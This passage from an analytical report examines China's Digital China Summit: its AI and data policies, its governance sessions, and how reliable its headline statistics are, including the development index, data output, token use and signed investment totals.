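- Companies along the AI supply chain should coordinate better.
- China should cooperate with other countries on computing power, data and talent.
- AI must stay safe, controllable and under human control.

China can pursue both self-reliance and foreign cooperation by seeking foreign partners and users for its AI while trying not to depend on foreign suppliers who might cut it off. Ding's mention of "suppression" in the first point suggests that he had American chip restrictions in mind.

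Digital China Summit (2026) assigns Hall 3 to "AI-driven innovation", with large models and embodied intelligence, meaning AI that controls robots and other machines. The same hall housed a zone for drones and flying vehicles. Elsewhere, the server maker Sugon showed a single cabinet with 640 AI processors in cooling liquid, which a company engineer said cut electricity costs by 30–40% compared with air cooling. China Mobile had another coffee robot, which picked up a cup and worked an ordinary machine, a more general skill than following a fixed brewing routine. People's Daily's *Future Prospects of Digital & Intelligent Technologies* (2026) quotes the robot's product manager describing it as a proof of concept on the way to a general household robot.

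The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, has since made this order of priorities national policy. Huanqiu reports that the plan devotes a part to digital and intelligent development and calls for building up the supply of computing, algorithms and data together. The 2023 plan did not name algorithms as one of its foundations.

### How datasets join data policy to AI policy

As a data agency, the NDA bases its claim to a role in AI policy largely on "high-quality datasets". These are collections of data that have been selected, cleaned and often labelled, for instance by marking the tumours on thousands of scans, so that they can be used to train AI models. Public text contains little of the information needed to train models for use in a cable factory or a hospital, where the useful records belong to companies and public bodies. Data policy already aimed to get such records into circulation.

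At the 2025 summit, for example, Inspur Yunzhou, an industrial software company, said it had used a cable manufacturer's data to train a specialised model for processing optical fibre and maintaining equipment, and that productivity rose 20%. The records had little obvious market before, but they became valuable once there was a model to train. AI thus offers one solution to the data exchanges' problem of unsold products, though it doesn't settle who owns the records or what they are worth.

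The NDA has built an industry around this. By 2024 it had seven data-labelling bases. Qiu (2026), in *2025年数字中国发展指数达170.1*, reported more than 110,000 high-quality datasets in 2025, over 85 petabytes of labelled data, and 18.3 billion yuan (about $2.5 billion) in output from labelling. At the 2026 summit, the NDA held its session on datasets in the hall that had hosted the opening ceremony that morning. The number of models using the datasets would be a better measure than the number of datasets, since one dataset might contain a hundred X-rays and another the records of a whole hospital system.

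AI now also produces much of the data that officials count. According to Xinhua's *China's 2025 data production hits 52.26 zettabytes* (2026), system software and AI generated 26.92 zettabytes in 2025, just over half the national total and more than connected devices for the first time. Because this figure combines software and AI, AI's own share can't be calculated from it. Growth in data output is also becoming a less reliable sign of new information about the economy, since a model can produce any amount of text or video on request.

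Liu prefers to cite the number of tokens used as evidence of progress. Tokens are the fragments of text or other data that a model reads and writes. Xinhua's *9th Digital China Summit to spotlight achievements, tech advancements, ecosystem development* (2026) reports daily use of 100 billion tokens in early 2024, 100 trillion at the end of 2025 and more than 140 trillion in March 2026. The Fujian government (2026) reports just over 1 trillion at the start of 2025, so daily use grew roughly a hundredfold that year.

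The number of users grew far less than the number of tokens. The NDA counted about 250 million users of generative AI at the end of 2024, and a year later 457 million people were using AI to answer questions, according to Huanqiu. Most of the growth in tokens must therefore come from heavier use. Agents explain much of this, because an agent may call a model dozens of times to finish one task. Token use is a good measure of demand for computing but a poor measure of economic benefit, because an agent that fails and tries again uses more tokens than one that succeeds at once.

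The summit's other headline figure for AI was China's 60% share of the world's AI patents. Xinhua's *Report shows China leads in AI patents, digital economy booms* (2026) takes this figure from the development report for 2025. The figure shows that Chinese organisations file many patents, which policy has long encouraged, but not how many of those patents matter to leading AI systems.

### Sessions on AI governance

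The 2026 summit had a sub-forum on innovation and governance of AI agents, hosted by the CAC and the industry ministry. Its programme of two hours and five minutes lists officials' remarks, keynotes, the release of results and discussion, but not the names of the speakers or documents. The Fujian government (2026) says only that twelve ministries and agencies, including the CAC, presented more than 30 policies, reports and standards across the whole summit.

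On 8 May, nine days after the sub-forum, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) introduced a policy on the same subject, AI agents, which the CAC had issued with the NDRC and the industry ministry. Since the sub-forum's two hosts were among the three agencies and the interval was so short, officials had probably finished most of the drafting by the time they met in Fuzhou. They may have previewed the policy there.

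The programme gives a rough idea of how much weight governance had. It lists 33 sub-forums, and six have titles that plainly concern AI:

| Subject of the sub-forum | Lead host | Governance or law? |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation and governance of AI agents | CAC and industry ministry | Yes |
| Large models, AI agents and foreign-related law | Renmin University | Yes |
| Data-driven embodied intelligence | China Unicom | No |
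| AI in farming and manufacturing | Sinomach, a state machinery group | No |
| Medical data and AI, with Hong Kong | Fujian Big Data Group | No |
| AI City | Huawei | No |

One or two more are borderline, such as Ant Group's sub-forum on the "emergence of intelligence" from isolated data. AI accounts for about 18% of the sub-forums, and its governance or law for 6%. *From Participants to Drivers* (2026) counts only 23 sub-forums, which matches the programme if the 14 sessions under four shared headings are counted as four. The two governance sessions overlapped on the afternoon of 29 April and were in different buildings, so nobody could attend both in full.

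Titles are an imperfect measure, since speakers at a session on hospitals or finance may spend half their time on safety. Outside the sub-forums, the China Information Association also held an exchange on moving from reliable data to trustworthy AI, and one of the contest's problems was to detect forged text in images.

Speakers at the earlier summits mostly named risks involving data and content. The 2024 forum on data resources and security covered related issues, but its main published result was the data survey. In 2025 China Telecom's chairman, Ke Ruiwen, warned of biased data, leaks of sensitive information and AI-generated disinformation. The head of the cybersecurity company Qi-Anxin warned of leaks and malicious misuse of data. A vice-president of Tencent Cloud called responsible AI a long-term priority, according to another article on the Fujian government's website. All three companies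 sell cloud or security services, so these warnings were partly about problems they offer to solve.

It is unclear whether anyone at the summits discussed severe or catastrophic risks, such as AI helping to make weapons or escaping human control. Ding's 2026 remark on human control comes closest, but Xinhua summarizes it in half a sentence without describing a scenario, so it could refer to advanced systems that people can no longer stop or to ordinary regulation. People's Daily's overview of the ninth summit mentions no discussion of such risks, but it covers only a few of more than 50 sessions. The sub-forum on agents would have been a natural place to discuss them.

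The World AI Conference in Shanghai is a more prominent venue than the Digital China Summit for Chinese leaders to discuss AI. Xi Jinping gave the keynote there in July 2026 and made four proposals on global AI governance. DigiChina asked specialists, including Arcesati in *Forum*, to assess the speech and the new World AI Cooperation Organization, which is also based in Shanghai.

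## What the summit's statistics and investment totals show

The 2023 plan required the authorities to monitor and evaluate the development of Digital China, but Xinhua's account of it did not specify what to measure. Officials have since used the summit to present two measures of that development, the yearly Digital China Development Report and, from 2025, a Digital China Development Index.

### The report and the index

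The CAC issued the report for 2022, and the National Data Administration (NDA) has issued it since. The report is largely a compilation of other bodies' figures, so definitions depend on the source. In the edition for 2024, the NDA's footnotes credit most figures to others, chiefly the industry ministry and the national internet information centre, but also foreign data providers and a few newspapers. That edition put China's core AI industry at nearly 600 billion yuan at the end of 2024, after it had almost doubled in four years. The next edition, according to Xinhua, put it at more than 1.2 trillion yuan. A wider definition probably explains part of the jump, though the industry may have doubled again in one year.

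For its edition, *数字中国发展报告（2022年）*, the CAC also compared 31 provincial-level regions against the 2522 framework, using agencies' data and an online questionnaire. The summary lists the top ten, with Zhejiang first and Fujian sixth, and credits the other 21 with "positive results" without naming them.

The Digital China Development Index is a single national figure, set at 100 for 2020. Xinhua's *Development index shows China's digital push is gaining speed* (2025) gives 150.51 for 2024, up 10.65%. GMT8 Press's *The Digital China Development Index in 2025 is 170.1* reports a 12.99% rise for 2025. The index has grown by an average of about 11.2% a year since 2020. The NDA's research institute leads the work on it, with partners including CAICT, Tsinghua University and the commerce ministry's research institute.

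Officials described the 2025 result as an acceleration, but the institute had changed the index from 10 primary and 47 secondary indicators to 10 primary, 26 secondary and 78 tertiary ones. Dividing the 2025 level of 170.1 by 1.1299 gives 150.5, the 2024 level under the old version, so the institute seems to have attached the new set of indicators to the old series without recalculating earlier years. If so, some or all of the extra 2.34 percentage points of growth could come from the change in indicators.

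The two announcements name only some of the primary indicators, including digital infrastructure, digital technology, data resources and international cooperation, and give no weights. One of the 2025 inputs, trade in digital services of over $430 billion, is a projection from the first half of the year. The infrastructure component rose 17.55% in 2024, and it will tend to push the index up as long as China keeps building, whether or not anyone uses what is built. The index also compares China only with its own past, so it can't measure progress towards the plan's aim of a leading world position by 2035.

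### Two measures of the digital economy

At the sixth summit, officials put China's digital economy at 50.2 trillion yuan (about $7.25 trillion) in 2022, or 41.5% of GDP, according to Xinhua's *China's digital economy grew to 50.2 trillion yuan in 2022* (2023). Two years later, Xinhua's *China produces 41.06 ZB of data in 2024* (2025) reported that core digital industries made up around 10% of GDP. The two percentages are not comparable because the first covers the whole digital economy and the second covers only its core industries.

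The larger figure comes from CAICT and has two parts. In its 2023 study, CAICT counted 9.2 trillion yuan from digital industries such as electronics, telecoms and software, and 41 trillion from "industrial digitalisation", the extra output and efficiency that traditional industries gain from digital technology. If a steelworks installs sensors and produces more steel as a result, the gain belongs in the second part. Nobody records such gains directly, so CAICT estimates them, and the estimate makes up over four-fifths of the total.

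The smaller figure covers only industries that supply digital technology, products, services or infrastructure, or that depend entirely on digital technology and data, so it includes the sensor maker but not the steelworks. The National Bureau of Statistics' *Value Added of China's Core Industries of the Digital Economy* (2025) identifies 126 subcategories of these industries and adds up their value added, which is their output minus the inputs they buy.

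| Measure | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Wide digital economy (CAICT) | 50.2 trillion yuan, 41.5% of GDP | 59.2 trillion yuan, 43.8% of GDP |
| Core digital industries (statistics bureau) | | 14.09 trillion yuan, 10.5% of GDP |
| Digital industry revenue (industry ministry) | | 35 trillion yuan |

The wide measure kept rising after the summit stopped featuring it, and in 2024 it was 4.2 times the narrow one. Officials at the 2025 summit also cited the revenue figure, which includes the cost of inputs, so comparing it with GDP overstates the sector's size.

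The narrow measure, the statistics bureau's count of core industries, is firmer than CAICT's estimates. In *中国数字经济发展研究报告（2025年）*, CAICT cautions that its estimates are academic research, not official government statistics, although the CAC had used such an estimate as a headline figure. By the bureau's count, core industries passed the NDA's 10% target for 2025 a year early, though the bureau published that result only in December 2025.

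### Data output before and after 2023

The CAC's report put China's data output for 2022 at 8.1 zettabytes (ZB), up 22.7%. Xinhua's *China reports production of 32.85 ZB of data in 2023* (2024) gave growth of 22.44%, but an increase from 8.1 ZB to 32.85 ZB would be about 300%, so the two totals cannot belong to the same series. The national data survey for 2024 lists 2022 output as 26.83 ZB, which is consistent with 22.44% growth and shows that officials had restated the 2022 figure at 3.3 times the original.

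The method had changed. The CAC's report credits its series to CAICT and an academy for cyberspace studies, while the new figure comes from the National Data Resource Survey. Researchers at the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Center (国家工业信息安全发展研究中心) wrote that they had widened the survey's scope, approached more kinds of respondents and added indicators. Their model covers phones, home devices, vehicles, sensors, factory machines, servers and software. They checked the results against estimates from outside bodies, including the market research firm IDC, and held eight rounds of expert review. They did not mention the 8.1 ZB figure, so it is unclear which change did most to raise the total.

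Reported storage capacity appears to depend heavily on what is counted. For 2023, the development report gave a total of 1.2 ZB, while the survey found 2.93 ZB by counting computing centres and the equipment of governments, companies and individuals.

Mixing the old and new series gives misleading results. The CAC's report put China's 8.1 ZB at 10.5% of world output, which implies a world total of about 77 ZB. Dividing the restated 26.83 ZB by that total would give China 35% of the world's data, but only because the Chinese figure was broadened without a matching change to the world figure. The new series is consistent from 2022 to 2025, with annual totals of 26.83, 32.85, 41.06 and 52.26 ZB, an average rise of 24.9% a year.

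### Signed investment

Signings at the 2023 summit reportedly totaled more than 600 projects and 335 billion yuan (about $48 billion). China News Service's *Key Projects at 8th Digital China Summit Secure RMB228B Investment* (2025) gives totals for 2025 and reports that the number of projects rose 8% from the previous summit and investment rose 12%. The 2024 totals can be calculated from these figures.

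| Summit | Projects | Investment, billion yuan | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Over 600 | 335 | Reported |
| 2024 | About 421 | About 204 | Implied by the 2025 growth rates |
| 2025 | 455 | 228 | Reported |

The 12% rise in 2025 followed a fall of nearly 40% and left investment about a third below the 2023 level. The 2025 total covers "key" projects in the digital economy, and the organisers may have used looser criteria for the 2023 list, so part of the fall may not be real.

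Totals from smaller ceremonies are easy to confuse with those for the whole summit. At a provincial ceremony in 2024, officials and companies signed 50 projects worth 31.9 billion yuan. Comparing that figure with the 2025 summit total would wrongly suggest a sevenfold increase. For 2026, Fuzhou Daily's *Fuzhou Inks 22 Key Digital Economy Projects Worth RMB 19 Billion* (2026) covers only the host city's ceremony, which featured a "representative" selection of projects. It is unclear whether the organisers published a total for the whole 2026 summit, so the trend after 2025 is unknown.

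The signed projects also commit the parties to very different things. Fuzhou's 22 projects include factories for AI servers and augmented-reality glasses, a strategic agreement with a maritime navigation centre, and a partnership with the city of Qingyang, in Gansu, to build a computing network. A factory has a cost and an opening date, while a cooperation agreement between two public bodies may have neither.

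The published totals don't show how many of the signed projects companies went on to build, which matters more than how many were signed. China News Service compares the 2025 signings with those of 2024, not with the number of 2024 projects under construction. Without a list of named projects and the money spent on each, the totals are evidence of how many deals local governments could assemble for the summit, not of investment that has taken place.

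### Who takes part

The 2025 summit drew a record of more than 360,000 participants and visitors. Most were probably members of the public, because the exhibition stayed open for a week that included the May Day holiday. Far fewer people attend as registered delegates. 数据猿, a Chinese trade newsletter, reported 24,000 delegates in 2026 and more than 400 exhibitors, up from 320 in 2023.

Company representatives made up 70% of attendees in 2025 and 75% of registered delegates in 2026, a slight rise if the organisers counted the same group both times. Companies also led four of the six sub-forums in 2026 whose titles were clearly about AI, and the founder of Unitree Robotics, a private robot maker, spoke at a main forum. But of the four companies that led those sub-forums, all except Huawei are state-owned, so some of the shift from ministries to companies is a shift within the state.

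Foreign participation is harder to judge because the published attendance figures include the share of attendees from companies but not the share from abroad. A UN official addressed the 2023 summit, and at a side event in 2026 the organisers launched a digital transformation centre with a foreign partner country. 数据猿 named "going overseas" as one of the 2026 summit's four themes, but that theme is more about Chinese companies selling abroad than about foreigners coming to Fuzhou.

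### Whether China met the 2025 aims

The plan set a goal of "important progress" by 2025. In its summary of the development report for that year, Xinhua reported "notable progress" in regulation, technology, datasets, AI infrastructure and digital talent. The wording is close to the plan's, but it is unclear whether any official body has checked progress on each of the plan's aims.

The evidence is strongest for infrastructure. The number of 5G base stations rose from 2.31 million at the end of 2022 to 4.25 million two years later, and every township had 5G by then. The NDA reported that China had met its five-year targets for 5G and gigabit networks ahead of schedule. The gap in internet access between urban and rural areas narrowed from 23.7 percentage points in 2021 to 17.9 in 2024, though a third of rural people were still offline.

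The statistics show less progress on the aim of "effectively releasing" the value of data. In the national survey for 2024, 62% of stored data was active. The survey's growth rates imply about 61% for the year before, so the share hardly changed. The survey also records a "small" rise in companies earning money directly from data, without giving a figure.

Government departments became better connected but did not form an integrated system. By the end of 2024, 53 central departments had joined the national data-sharing network. That year, the authorities were still removing surplus government apps and issuing guidance meant to let grassroots staff report the same data only once.

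The best evidence of technological breakthroughs comes from CAICT's tests of leading AI models. Chinese models trailed American ones in reasoning by 11.16 points in December 2024 but by only 3.5 in July 2025. This is progress towards one of the plan's aims, although CAICT also found that foreign restrictions on technical services and components were holding back productivity gains elsewhere in the economy.

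China therefore met the infrastructure aim on any reasonable reading, and most likely fell short of the data aim. "Important progress" is too vague a standard to determine whether it met the others.

### Policy platform, geopolitics or publicity

Officials present the summit as a place where policy is made public and put to use. The policies, reports and standards that the Fujian government counted at the 2026 summit are good evidence that policy is made public there. There is less evidence that delegates shape the policies. For example, officials had probably almost finished the policy on AI agents before the delegates met.

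Pacific Forum, a Honolulu institute, reads Digital China as a geopolitical strategy. The plan's chapter on the Digital Silk Road and international rules supports this, as does the NDA's list of digital economy memorandums with 21 countries. Chinese companies are also expanding abroad. CAICT cites the cloud data centre that Huawei launched in Cairo together with a large Arabic-language model. But CAICT ranks China only seventh in the world for cross-border data flows, behind countries as small as Singapore. The geopolitical reading fits the national programme better than the summit in Fuzhou, where most of the reported business is domestic.

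The plan itself supports seeing the summit as publicity, since it lists the event among the ways to create a good atmosphere. The organisers also seek attention abroad. On opening day in 2026, an Australian newswire carried the Digital China Summit Organizing Committee's press release *The 9th Digital China Summit opens in Fuzhou, Fujian Province* (2026), distributed through Xinhua. Seeking publicity doesn't contradict the official account, since a ministry can release a genuine policy at an event designed to attract attention.

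The official and geopolitical accounts both pay too little attention to Fujian's own interest. *The 9th Digital China Summit Promotes Exhibition and Investment in Chengdu* (2026) describes a promotion that the organisers held in January 2026 in Chengdu, 1,500 kilometres inland. Fujian's cities took turns pitching their digital industries to companies and trade associations there, more than three months before ministers spoke in Fuzhou.
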